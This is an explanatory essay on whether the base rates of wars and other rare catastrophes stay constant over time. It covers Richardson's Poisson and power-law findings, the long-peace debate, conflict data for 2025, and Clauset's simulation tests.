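# Are the base rates of rare catastrophes stable? Wars, trend tests and forecasting

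## What does it mean for a base rate to stay constant, and why are rare large events hard to judge?

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or exposure. Most forecasts of rare disasters start from one. An insurer pricing flood cover counts past floods, and a historian asked about the risk of another world war counts past wars. A forecaster who answers "about once a century" assumes that such events will be as likely in the next century as they were in the last. That assumption is hard to check because there are so few past cases.

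War is the case in which researchers have argued most closely over whether the base rate is constant. In the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the great powers have not fought each other on the scale of the World Wars. Scholars disagree about whether the danger fell or the world has been lucky.

A process is "stationary" if its statistical rules do not change over time, though its outcomes vary. Rolling a fair die is a stationary process, even when it lands on six five times in a row. If someone secretly weights the die halfway through a game, the process is no longer stationary, but a player who sees only the throws may take a long time to notice.

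For catastrophes, the rules cover the arrival rate, which is the average number of new events per year, and severity, which is the size of one event, usually measured for wars in battle deaths. Most of the debate relies on the Correlates of War (CoW) data set, which has 95 interstate wars of at least 1,000 battle deaths from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Aaron Clauset, 2019) gives an average of 1.91 years between the start of one war and the start of the next. Severities range from 1,000 to 16,634,907 battle deaths, with the Second World War the most severe.

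The simplest stationary model of timing is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. However long the world has gone without a war, the chance of one starting tomorrow is the same. If the arrival rate is λ, the probability of exactly n events in a year is e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!. The formula works for alpha particles leaving a radioactive source and, in a famous early example, for deaths of cavalrymen by horse kick. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, tried it on wars. He took a list compiled by the political scientist Quincy Wright, counted 299 outbreaks between 1500 and 1931 (so λ is about 0.69), and compared the years with what the formula predicts:

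| Wars beginning in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | More than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Years expected | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about three times in ten.

War sizes need a different rule because they do not cluster around an average as human heights do. In a power law, the probability of size x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Each time the size grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it is multiplied by the same factor, 10^(−(α−1)). Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars above 7,061 battle deaths, so the factor is about 0.3. A war that has passed 10,000 deaths therefore has roughly a 30% chance of passing 100,000, and a war that has passed 100,000 has the same chance of passing a million.

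Putting timing and size together gives the basic model:

rate of events larger than x = arrival rate × probability that an event exceeds x

In the CoW data, wars begin at a rate of about 0.52 a year, and a quarter of them exceed 26,625 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 0.13 a year, or one such war every seven or eight years. For larger sizes, where there are few cases, the share has to be estimated from the power law. It puts about 4% of wars above a million deaths, or roughly one every fifty years. Wars could become rarer but also deadlier once begun, so a fall in the number of wars would not necessarily mean fewer very large ones.

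### Quiet spells and clusters

Suppose a catastrophe comes once a century on average and follows a Poisson process. The probability of seeing none in t years is exp(−t/100), so for 81 years it is exp(−0.81), or about 44%. If the rate had halved at the start of those 81 years, the probability would be about 67%. Seeing no catastrophe is therefore about 1.5 times as likely under the halved rate, which is some evidence of a change but too little to persuade anyone who had reasons to doubt it. The quiet would have to last 300 years before its probability under the old rate fell to 5%, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that the rate hasn't changed.

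The economist Michael Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, makes the same point using huge wars that occur every 80 years on average. He says the world could easily go 150 years without one. By the formula, the chance of no such war in any particular 150-year period is about 15%. "Easily" may be a little strong, but a gap that long wouldn't be astonishing.

Events that occur at a constant rate are often unevenly spaced, but people expect them to be regular, which is part of why rare catastrophes are hard to judge. Melbourne Urbanist's *What does ‘random’ look like?* (2011) illustrates this with two patterns of dots from the psychologist Steven Pinker. The random pattern is full of clumps and voids, like stars. The smoother one resembles glow-worms on a cave ceiling, which keep their distance from each other because they eat whatever comes within reach. Without some mechanism like this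 to space them out, random events tend to cluster. In a Poisson process with a constant rate of one catastrophe a century, half of all gaps are shorter than 69 years and about one in ten is shorter than a decade, while one in seven is longer than two centuries. The twentieth century could be described as two disasters within a generation followed by a long calm, and a Poisson process will occasionally produce that pattern without any change in its rate.

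Some clustering is too strong for a Poisson process, though, so the word "stationary" needs care. Richardson cut his 432 years into blocks of different lengths and compared the variance of the counts with their mean. Under the Poisson law the ratio should be close to 1. It was an unremarkable 1.09 for single years, but 3.56 for eight blocks of 54 years, and the probability of a ratio that high by chance was below 0.001. The emptiest block, 1716 to 1769, had 16 outbreaks and the fullest, 1824 to 1877, had 54. Richardson compared the loss of this pattern in one-year cells to mincing meat until nobody can see the fat and the lean. He found no sign of a steady drift over the whole period, with 143 outbreaks in the first half and 156 in the second.

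Wright listed the parts of some big wars separately, which led Richardson to count the First World War as five wars, but neither the emptiest block nor the fullest contains any of these split wars, so the clumping looks real. One reading is that the world moves between calm and violent spells according to fixed rules. Such a process is stationary over centuries even though its rate changes from one generation to another. It would still mislead a forecaster who used the long-run average. In 1770 that average would have been a bad summary of the previous half-century, and someone who expected the calm to continue would eventually have been wrong too. Eight blocks are also too few to distinguish switching under fixed rules from changes that happened once and never reversed.

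Conflicts worldwide can also look Poisson when those between individual pairs of states do not. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between one conflict and the next within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and displays of force as well as wars. Between about 250 and 20,000 days, the gaps followed a power law. Many pairs returned to conflict quickly and some went decades without one, which is quite unlike what a constant rate for each pair would produce. They argue that earlier studies missed this because those studies pooled all conflicts together. Combining many separate irregular sequences does tend to produce a pattern close to Poisson. A good Poisson fit for the whole world is therefore weak evidence about the pattern of conflict between any particular pair of states.

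### Why averages of deaths mislead

Rarity is a problem for any count of catastrophes. Death tolls bring a further one, which comes from the tail exponent.

The average size of a war is the sum of each possible size multiplied by its probability. With α at 1.53, wars in each tenfold band of sizes are about 0.3 times as likely as those in the band below but ten times as large, so each band adds about three times as much to the average as the one below it. The sum therefore grows without limit, and in theory the mean is infinite, as it is for any exponent of 2 or less. The true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. But if the power law holds up to that limit, the true average depends mostly on wars larger than any yet fought, so the average of past wars is a poor guide to it.

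Clauset illustrates such data by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If we measured everyone in random order, the running average would fall during long stretches of tiny people and jump whenever we reached a giant. Someone who measured only one of those stretches would have plenty of data and would report that Americans were getting shorter.

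Deaths in war behave like this. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) recounts Richardson's record of violence from about 1820 to 1950, which lists 315 wars. In that record, the two World Wars killed some 36 million people, about 60% of all deaths from deliberate killing, including murders. Almost any stretch of years that misses those two wars looks like progress. Counting the wars above some death threshold avoids the unstable average, since the Second World War then counts as one event like any other, but it can leave a tiny sample. Richardson's record has only two wars with more than ten million deaths.

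### How war became the test case

Richardson was a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in France during the First World War. His main work on war, *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, came out in 1960, seven years after his death. Two of his claims still frame the debate. The first, which also appears in the 1944 paper, was that wars begin at a constant rate. He had also compiled his own list of conflicts, chosen by number of dead regardless of their legal or political standing. The 63 smaller wars on it between 1820 and 1929 fitted the Poisson law just as well, and so did the dates on which they ended.

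Richardson's second claim was that war sizes follow a power law. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, traces this claim to a 1948 paper and the 1960 book. Richardson actually needed two power laws. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, give his exponents as roughly 2.4 for killings of up to about 1,000 people and 1.5 for larger ones. The exponent of 1.5 is very near Clauset's modern figure, and Clauset's tests on the CoW wars broadly support both of Richardson's claims.

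Richardson wrote in the 1960 book that the variations in his record "might be merely random", and he saw no general movement towards more or fewer fatal quarrels. He did notice a slight hint of contagion, meaning that a war already under way might raise the chance of another. He had also warned in 1944 that when data pass a test for the Poisson law, this shows only that there is no objection to the law so far, and that "a more searching test might still reject it".

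His data ended at about the start of the period in question here. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the years since 1945 the long peace in an article in the journal *International Security*. He wrote, in a passage quoted by International Policy Digest, that the Cold War had brought the century's "longest period of stability in relations among the great powers". He did not mean that killing had stopped. A year later, in lines reproduced by E-International Relations, he listed the period's limited wars and its revolutionary and ethnic violence, and asked whether it was stretching things to call it peace.

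In 1991 the political scientist Jack Levy put the probability of 44 years without a war among the great powers at about 0.5%, based on the previous five centuries. That is far lower than the 44% above because it uses a different base rate. In a Poisson model, a probability of 0.5% implies that great powers used to fight each other about once every eight years, counting wars of any size.

Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, disputed that the peace was unusual. They looked at pairs of powers and found that spells of 42 peaceful years between two of them were common. That is an easier standard to meet, since two powers can stay at peace while others fight. Their list of wars is more informative. It has ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides. Nine came before the end of 1945, or about one every fourteen years. At that rate, the probability of 44 years without one is about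 5%. The tenth is Korea, where China, which CoW classes as a major power from 1950, fought the United States, Britain and France. If Korea counts, the relevant probability is that of at most one such war in 44 years, which is about 19%. The same formula therefore gives probabilities from one in two hundred to nearly one in five, depending on which centuries are used to calculate the base rate and whether Korea counts.

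Pinker brought this specialist question to the public in 2011 with *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that most kinds of violence have declined over long stretches of history, from tribal raiding and judicial torture to homicide and the spanking of children. The long peace is one of six declines he describes. In the opening paragraph, he writes that the decline "is not guaranteed to continue". The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb attacked the part about war as a statistical illusion. He and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo then argued that the record gives no grounds for believing in any trend, and by 2016 they were debating Spagat and Pinker in articles in *Significance*, a magazine for statisticians.

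The two sides are closer on some points than their tone suggests. Pinker (2013), in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, asks whether the decline of war might be a fluke and says that only time will tell. Spagat, who leans towards a real decline, grants that the timing and size of wars are consistent with no change in the underlying risk. He distinguishes a fall in violence, which the record shows, from a fall in the risk of violence, which has to be inferred. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker allows that the chance of war may have fallen while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive. In the basic model, this means a lower arrival rate with a heavier tail, so the rate of the very largest wars could have risen or fallen.

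## What exactly is supposed to be rising or falling?

The claim that war is declining is too vague to test. A researcher first has to decide which conflicts count as wars, whether to count new wars or deaths, how small a war can be, where one war ends and the next begins, what to divide the totals by, and what kind of change to look for. Clauset warns that different decisions can lead to opposite conclusions, and they do, sometimes within a single data set.

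### Which wars are on the list?

CoW, the source of most of the figures so far, lists wars between states. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it counts a power as a state only if Britain or France recognised it at the time, which removes most of the wars outside Europe. *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) finds only 38 CoW wars between 1816 and 1913, of which 16 were purely European. None were in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, although European armies conquered much of both in that period, and none involved China before 1884, so the Opium Wars are missing.

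They prefer Project Mars, the political scientist Jason Lyall's data set. Its rules depend on how people fought, not on who recognised them (they reprint the rules in *Appendix 1. The Mars Definition of Conventional War*). A belligerent needs a capital, a population it can tax and a uniformed army that fights along recognisable front lines, and the war needs at least 500 battlefield deaths. Civil wars fought this way qualify, but purely guerrilla wars do not. Vietnam is included because part of it was conventional. Mars has 252 wars between 1800 and 2011 and 250 belligerents, compared with 95 belligerents in CoW.

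The two lists lead to opposite pictures of the nineteenth century. In CoW, wars began about half as often in that century as after 1950 and killed less than a third as many soldiers a year. In Mars, wars began almost twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950. Deaths per year were still higher after 1950, but by less than 50%, and as a share of world population they were more than twice as high in the nineteenth century. Some of the contrast comes from errors in CoW's death figures. Spagat and colleagues point out that CoW's figure for the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–1988 is at least double the actual toll, an error that makes it the third-largest war on the list.

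Even within Mars, the answer depends on which wars one looks at:

| Year the war began | Wars | Wars per year | Wars above 100,000 battle deaths | Average gap between these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | about 150 | 1.5 | 3 | 33 years |
| 1900–1950 | about 53 | 1.04 | 7 | 7 years |
| 1951–2011 | 49 | 0.80 | 4 | 15 years |

The overall frequency of wars fell steadily, but very large wars were about twice as frequent after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, and about half as frequent as in the years between. With so few cases, one war can shift the comparison. The Korean War, for which Mars records at least 540,000 battle deaths, began in 1950 and so counts towards the middle period. If the dividing line were a year earlier, there would be six very large wars in the middle period and five in the last.

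Mars is the better record of nineteenth-century violence because it counts colonial conquest, which a forecaster might otherwise mistake for peace. But it begins in 1800, so it includes the Napoleonic Wars, while CoW nominally begins in 1816, just after them. The more violent a dataset's opening years, the calmer later years look. Colonial rule also abolished many of the polities that Mars counts as belligerents, so part of the later fall may reflect there being fewer independent armies to fight each other.

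### Beginnings, running totals and deaths

CoW and Mars record when each war began, which is what an arrival rate requires. News reports more often give the number of conflicts under way. If neither the arrival rate nor the length of wars is changing, the two are related by a simple formula:

average number under way = arrival rate × average duration

If one war begins every two years and each lasts two years, one war is under way on average. If wars lasted six years instead, three would be under way, even though wars began no more often. A rising number of active conflicts can therefore mean that more are beginning or that fewer are ending.

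Deaths per year depend on the arrival rate of wars and on the average deaths per war, which is unstable, as described earlier. They also depend on which deaths are counted. For the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, Mars gives roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in battle, but historians put total deaths in the tens of millions. Most long-run data sets cover only battle deaths, because nobody has consistent figures over two centuries for civilian deaths or deaths from disease and famine.

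Researchers have disagreed even about whether battle deaths have fallen since 1945. *The Waning of War is Real* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2013) argued that they had, in reply to Gohdes and Price, who saw no evidence of a decline. According to Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), conflicts involving a state caused more battle deaths in the five years to 2025 than in the previous twenty years together. A count of war onsets would show little of this increase, because a war like the one in Ukraine adds one to the count however many people it kills.

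### The record year of 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists the eight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's conflicts in Syria and in Yemen, and the American and British conflict with Yemen's Houthis.

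The number of conflicts can set a record when the number of large wars does not. UCDP includes a conflict once it causes 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, whereas a CoW war needs 1,000 battle deaths. *Global Comparison of Warring Groups in 2002–2007*, which uses UCDP's data, notes that the 25-death threshold is low enough to include low-intensity conflicts. Of the record 65 conflicts in 2025, only 13 reached 1,000 deaths, which is the most since 1992 but not the most since 1946.

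The deaths were also unevenly spread. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of about 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving a state. The war between Israel and Hamas added 14,400, and the fighting between Sudan's government and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces another 12,200. The other 62 conflicts averaged about 500 deaths each. By Rustad's figures, there were more conflicts involving a state in 2025 than in 2024, but fewer battle deaths in them.

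Published death totals for 2025 range from 153,000 to more than 255,000, mostly because they cover different kinds of violence. UCDP's headline figure of 244,600 includes the 153,000, about 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels, and about 76,500 deaths in one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians. In its news release, PRIO rounds the total to 245,000 and calls all the deaths battle-related, although almost a third were from one-sided violence. The web page summary of PRIO's *Conflict trends* gives "more than 255,000", which doesn't match PRIO's other figures and may be a mistake.

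The rankings are easier to reconcile. Uppsala calls 2025 the second-bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and PRIO calls it the third-deadliest since 1989. Nova News' *Global conflicts reach 80-year high as civilian deaths surge in 2025* reports that only 1994 and 2021 had higher tolls, so both rankings are right.

Totals also change after publication. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first reported almost 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024, but a year later the figure had risen to 187,000. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) first counted 61 conflicts for 2024. Rustad says that 65 is six more than in any earlier year, which implies that UCDP has since lowered its 2024 count to 59 or fewer. Anyone who compares a new total with an old press release may mistake a revision for a trend.

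From 2024 to 2025, total deaths rose by about 57,600. Deaths from one-sided violence rose by about 62,300, from 14,200 to 76,500, mostly because of massacres in Sudan. One-sided violence therefore accounts for the whole increase, and other deaths fell by about 4,700. The doubling of interstate conflicts is still worrying, because large wars between states usually begin as smaller ones, and Rustad notes that the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. But the doubling is a sign of how willing states are to fight, and a poor guide to how many people died.

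### Does better medicine hide wars?

A fixed threshold is also a problem over two centuries because many wounds that used to kill soldiers no longer do. Soldiers now have body armour, better tourniquets and helicopter evacuation. Fazal (2014), in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, argues that the improved survival makes war look rarer than it is. Good Authority, a political science website, puts the historical ratio at three wounded for every soldier killed, and the present one at close to ten for countries such as the United States.

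A war with 4,000 killed or wounded would include 1,000 deaths at the old ratio, enough to enter CoW. At the new ratio it would include about 360, too few for either CoW or Mars. Fazal's longer paper, *Dead Wrong?*, concludes that war has become less fatal but not necessarily less frequent.

Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine has had this effect, at least for rich countries, but deny that it makes the decline less real. Better medicine also explains much of the fall in maternal deaths, and nobody concludes that this fall is an illusion. They add that counts of battle deaths omit disease, which killed far more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War. If the data included disease, the decline would look steeper.

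This reply works if the question is how many soldiers die, but anyone asking how often states go to war needs Fazal's correction. If the number of wounded per death rises from three to ten, the share of casualties who die falls from one in four to one in eleven, so deaths fall by a factor of 2.75. If every war shrank by that factor, then under Clauset's power law the number of wars above any high threshold would fall by about 40%, even if states fought as often and as hard as before.

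An effect that large could be mistaken for a real decline in war. But it is an upper limit, because few armies have medical care as good as the American military's. It also couldn't explain why there hasn't been another world war, since the Second World War would still have killed about six million soldiers if its deaths were reduced by the same factor. Fazal's later review, *Is War in Decline?* (2025), accepts that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but concludes that war in general has not necessarily declined.

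### Is the Second World War one war?

The Second World War can count as one event, about thirty or 155, depending on what is counted. CoW's data on disputes between states treat it as a single main dispute and record at least 30 related ones separately. The same data contain 12 disputes over the Spratly Islands, which have about five square kilometres of land in the South China Sea. Counting the pairs of countries on opposite sides of the war instead gives 155. Seven Axis countries fought 18 others, which makes 126 pairs. France's change of side adds 17, and the later defections of Italy, Bulgaria and Romania add 12.

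Harrison and Wolf (2011) open the abstract of *The Frequency of Wars* by stating that wars are increasingly frequent. They based this on a count of the pairs of countries in dispute each year from 1870 to 2001. The number grew by about 2% a year, with surprisingly little lasting disturbance from the World Wars. Growth at that rate multiplies the count by about 13 over the period.

Most of the disputes were not wars. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) replied in *Wars are becoming less frequent* that the trend was probably an artefact of the data and that wars between states had in fact become rarer. They pointed out that only 313 of the 1,553 disputes involving the use of force, about a fifth, had any recorded deaths. Some consisted of a coastguard seizing a foreign fishing boat.

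In a rejoinder written before that reply reached print, Harrison and Wolf (2012), in *The Frequency of Wars*, conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war". By their count, the data contain 107 wars, 1,553 lesser uses of force and 569 displays of force, so fewer than one event in twenty was a war. But they denied that the rest were trivial. Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia, for example, is in the data as a use of force with no recorded deaths. They also said that the upward trend remains when they exclude the displays of force and all years before 1914.

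The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Harrison and Wolf granted in their original paper that the number of wars had been flat or falling since 1816. The increase was in the number of pairs of states that threatened or used force against each other. That would imply a growing danger of large wars only if disputes were as likely to escalate as before, but their own figures show that full-scale wars fell as a proportion of disputes over the twentieth century.

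Coalitions cause a similar problem. Harrison and Wolf cite work by Joseph Hewitt showing that a growing share of the world's countries was at war between 1946 and 2005. Critics answered that many of those countries had joined coalitions symbolically, without exchanging fire with the enemy. In the 2025 figures, by contrast, one regional crisis appears as four separate conflicts, all involving Israel or the Houthis. The eight interstate conflicts in those figures are therefore hardly the independent events that a Poisson process assumes.

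### What should the totals be divided by?

Harrison and Wolf's upward trend disappears when they divide by the number of pairs of states that could have fought. The world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. The number of pairs among n states is n(n − 1)/2, so 50 states form 1,225 pairs and 195 states form 18,915. If the same number of wars began each year, the rate per pair would fall to about a fifteenth of its starting value.

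Suppose a war between two states begins every two years. If the number of states grows from 50 to 195, an average state's chance of entering a new war in a given year falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but the world has as many new wars as before. Whether that counts as a decline depends on whose risk is meant. A person deciding which country to live in might care about the risk per state, while a forecaster asked whether any war will begin next year needs the total number of new wars. Harrison and Wolf argue that the total matters because all countries share one planet.

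Clauset objects to dividing by the number of pairs because it assumes that every pair is equally likely to fight, independently of the others. There is plenty of evidence against this. Most pairs are too far apart or too weak to reach each other, including many of the pairs that decolonisation added. Counting them inflates the divisor and exaggerates the fall in the rate of war.

A compromise is to count only pairs of states that are neighbours or include a major power. *Is War Disappearing?*, by Miles Williams, does this for new confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014, including threats and displays of force. In 1816 about half of all pairs qualified. The rate of confrontations per qualifying pair was unusually low in the early nineteenth century and jumped around the World Wars, but otherwise it kept returning to a little under 0.75% a year. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist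 who helped devise a finer measure of opportunities to fight, had reached about the same conclusion with older data. Dividing by these pairs produces neither Harrison and Wolf's rise nor the steep fall that comes from counting every pair.

Deaths need a different divisor. Miles Williams, in *Is War Less Deadly?*, takes the confrontations that became full wars, uses the highest available estimate of each death toll, and tries four measures:

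| Measure of a war's deadliness | Who it treats as exposed | Trend, 1816–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | No one in particular, since it ignores population | Flat |
| Deaths per head of world population | Everyone alive, wherever they live | Falling |
| Deaths per head of the belligerents' population | People whose countries are fighting | Falling |
| Deaths per soldier | Members of the armies involved | Falling |

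Comparing wars that began after 1939 with earlier ones gives the same pattern. Williams works with logarithms of deaths so that a few enormous wars don't dominate the result. This gives a fair picture of the typical war but little information about the largest ones.

Williams thinks better medicine is the most convincing explanation for the falling rates. Population growth alone seems insufficient, since deaths also fell relative to the size of armies, which have grown more slowly than populations. But total deaths per war stayed flat, so arithmetically the whole fall in deaths per soldier comes from larger armies. Medicine can be part of the explanation only if something else, such as larger armies or more powerful weapons, would otherwise have raised total deaths.

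World population is the most disputed divisor. A war that kills 100,000 soldiers causes 10 deaths per 100,000 people in a world of one billion, roughly the population in 1800, but 1.25 in a world of eight billion, so the same war looks eight times milder. Clauset argues that dividing by world population makes sense only if violence grows in proportion to population everywhere, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. He sees little evidence that the sizes or rates of conflicts grow in that way.

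Spagat and colleagues defend dividing war deaths by population by comparing them with homicides. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its homicide rate, and both facts are useful. Dividing by population is a reasonable way to describe whether an ordinary person is less likely to die in battle than in 1850. But it can't show that the process producing wars has changed, unless there is independent reason to think that an unchanged process would produce more deaths as the population grew.

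Richardson tried to supply such a reason with a theoretical model. In a passage that Spagat and colleagues quote, he predicted that the number of wars should grow with world population raised to the power 0.57, so an eightfold increase in population would bring only about 3.3 times as many wars. He had found a slight decrease instead, and took this as "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that mankind had become less warlike since 1829. His model may be wrong, but he stated openly how he expected population to matter. People who divide by population make the same kind of assumption, with an exponent of 1, usually without arguing for it.

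### A step, a slope or a heavier tail

The last decision is what kind of change to look for. Suppose the arrival rate of large wars either halved overnight in 1945 or has fallen by 1% a year since then. By 2026, the gradual decline would have brought the rate down to 44% of its old level, compared with 50% for the sudden drop. But the average rate over those 81 years would be 68% of the old level with the gradual decline, and 50% with the sudden drop. A comparison of averages before and after 1945 would therefore detect the gradual decline less easily, even though it leaves the world safer today.

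The choice of data can also affect whether change looks gradual or sudden. In Mars, the number of wars beginning each year fell from 1.5 to 1.04 and then to 0.80, which looks like a gradual decline. In CoW, the rate doubled around 1900 and has since stayed roughly level, which looks like a sudden increase. Deaths per year show neither pattern in either data set, because they were much higher in the first half of the twentieth century than before or after.

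Wars in the Mars dataset became rarer after the nineteenth century, but a larger share of them were very large. About 2% of the wars that began in the nineteenth century killed more than 100,000 soldiers, compared with 13% from 1900 to 1950 and 8% after 1950. The median war was also larger after 1950 than before, but smaller relative to world population.

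## Does the record of wars since 1823 fit a process that never changed?

A researcher can test whether luck explains the long peace since the Second World War by simulating many histories of war under rules that never change. If many of those histories contain a period as quiet, luck is a believable explanation. If hardly any do, something has probably changed. Clauset ran this test in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and repeated it in simpler form in his later chapter. He used the 95 CoW wars, counted battle deaths without dividing them by population, and treated the Second World War as the point when the rules might have changed.

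### Fitting the sizes and the dates

Before simulating anything, Clauset checked whether Richardson's two rules describe the real wars. The power law for sizes holds only above some minimum, because the smaller wars bend away from it. The usual procedure tries every possible minimum and keeps the one that gives the closest fit, which is how he settled on 7,061 battle deaths. According to a commentary from the University of Oslo, 51 wars lie above that line and 44 below it. The exponent then comes from a formula that picks the value under which the observed sizes would have been most likely:

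α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / 7,061)

Here n is 51, and the sum runs over the deaths xᵢ in each of those wars. The formula gives his exponent of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. That exponent implies an average logarithm of about 1.9, so a typical war in this group killed between six and seven times the minimum, or about 47,000 soldiers. If the wars had been larger relative to the minimum, the exponent would have been smaller.

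Even the best-fitting power law can fit badly, so Clauset generated many artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve and measured how far each one strayed from it. The p value is the share of artificial sets that strayed further than the real wars did. It was 0.78, so the real wars follow the curve more closely than most of the sets generated from it.

The dates of the wars fit less well. The gaps between one onset and the next range from 0 to 18 years. If wars arrive at a constant rate, gaps in whole years should follow a geometric distribution, in which the probability of a gap falls by the same factor with each extra year. Clauset fitted this to the gaps of at least a year and got a p value of 0.13, meaning that the real gaps fit worse than about seven out of eight artificial sets. The real gaps also have a visible break at five years, which he attributes to chance. That is reasonable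 with a p value of 0.13, though the fit is not strong.

Neither check depends on the order of events. Shuffling the sizes of the wars, or the gaps between their dates, would leave both p values unchanged, so a good fit to the whole record is poor evidence about whether the process changed in 1945. Splitting the record at that year tests for a change more directly. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, fitted separate power laws to the CoW wars of 1816–1945 and 1946–2007, and got exponents of 1.54 and 1.55. The match is close, but so few big wars have begun since 1945 that it could easily be a coincidence.

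### Replaying two centuries

Clauset's simulation kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a new size, drawn at random from the full list of 95 real sizes. The same size can therefore come up several times or not at all. In one simulated history, the Crimean War might kill 16.6 million soldiers. About 37% of the simulated histories will contain no war as deadly as the Second World War, and about 26% will contain two or more. The process is stationary because every war has the same chance of becoming enormous, whenever it begins.

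This version takes war sizes directly from the record, so its result doesn't depend on whether they follow a power law. Clauset also tried two models that allow more variation from one history to the next, and reached similar conclusions.

The simulation keeps the starting dates fixed, so it tests which wars grew large, not whether fewer began. This limitation matters less because the rate at which wars begin in CoW has been roughly level since about 1900. The calm after 1940 therefore comes mainly from a smaller share of wars growing large.

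Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter of the list, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. He says that other high thresholds give similar results. There are 24 such wars, spread very unevenly:

| Wars beginning in | Large wars | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1823–1939 (both periods above) | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

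He then counted how many simulated histories contained comparable periods. About 62% had a spell of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and about 11% had ten or more large wars within 27 years. A long peace is therefore common even when the underlying process never changes. A period as violent as 1914–1939 is less common, though not rare enough to rule out chance, so on these figures it needs more explanation than the long peace.

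If the rules really are constant, the chance of at least one more war as deadly as the Second World War is high. Clauset puts it at 43% per century. The 181-year record contains one such war, which by itself implies a chance of about 42%. The power law, which uses all 51 wars above 7,061 deaths, gives about 37%, so the estimate doesn't depend entirely on that one war. But moving the power law's exponent, α, by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 23% to 55%.

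### Three questions about the same counts

The figure of 62% makes the long peace look unremarkable. Yet the same counts, 19 large wars in 117 years and then 5 in 64, also support much lower probabilities, depending on what one asks:

| Question | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| If the rate before 1940 was exactly 19 wars in 117 years, how likely are five or fewer in 1940–2003? | 0.05 |
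| If the rate is unknown but was the same in both periods, how likely is it that five or fewer of the 24 wars fall in 1940–2003? | 0.10 |
| How likely is a spell this quiet somewhere between 1823 and 2003? | 0.62 |

The 0.05 figure comes from treating the old rate as known and carrying it forward. At 19 wars in 117 years, we would expect about 10.4 large wars in 64 years, and the Poisson formula gives a probability of 0.054 for five or fewer. This is the right calculation for judging a forecast. If someone had predicted in 1940 that large wars would keep occurring once every 6.2 years on average, the following 64 years would have counted against that forecast, but not quite enough to reject it at the conventional threshold.

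But the old rate is only an estimate from 19 wars. The true rate could have been lower, with chance producing more wars than expected before 1940. Comparing the two periods without assuming a rate avoids this problem. If the rate never changed, each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to begin in any of the 181 years, so each had a 64/181 chance, or about 35%, of beginning in the later period. The expected number in that period is 8.5, and the binomial formula gives a probability of 0.098 for five or fewer. This is the right calculation for someone who had a reason in advance to suspect a change at that date and wants to know whether the periods differ.

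The size of the correction depends on how much data there is on the early period. Spagat and van Weezel use a longer list, compiled by Kristian Gleditsch, that includes civil wars and has 362 wars beginning up to 1945 and 212 after. They rank the wars by deaths relative to world population. The three deadliest, the two World Wars and the American Civil War, all came in the first group. Taking the early rate of 3 in 362 as known, they calculate a probability of 0.17 that none of the next 212 wars would be as deadly. Treating the rate as unknown means calculating instead the probability that the three deadliest of 574 wars would all fall among the first 362 by chance, which is 0.25.

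The figure is as high as 0.62 because the quiet period can fall anywhere in the record. A 181-year record has 118 possible 64-year windows, and Clauset counts a simulated history if at least one of them is quiet. The windows overlap heavily, so they are far from being 118 separate chances, but allowing any of them still raises the probability a lot. At the average rate for the whole record, a given window has only about a 15% chance of containing five or fewer large wars.

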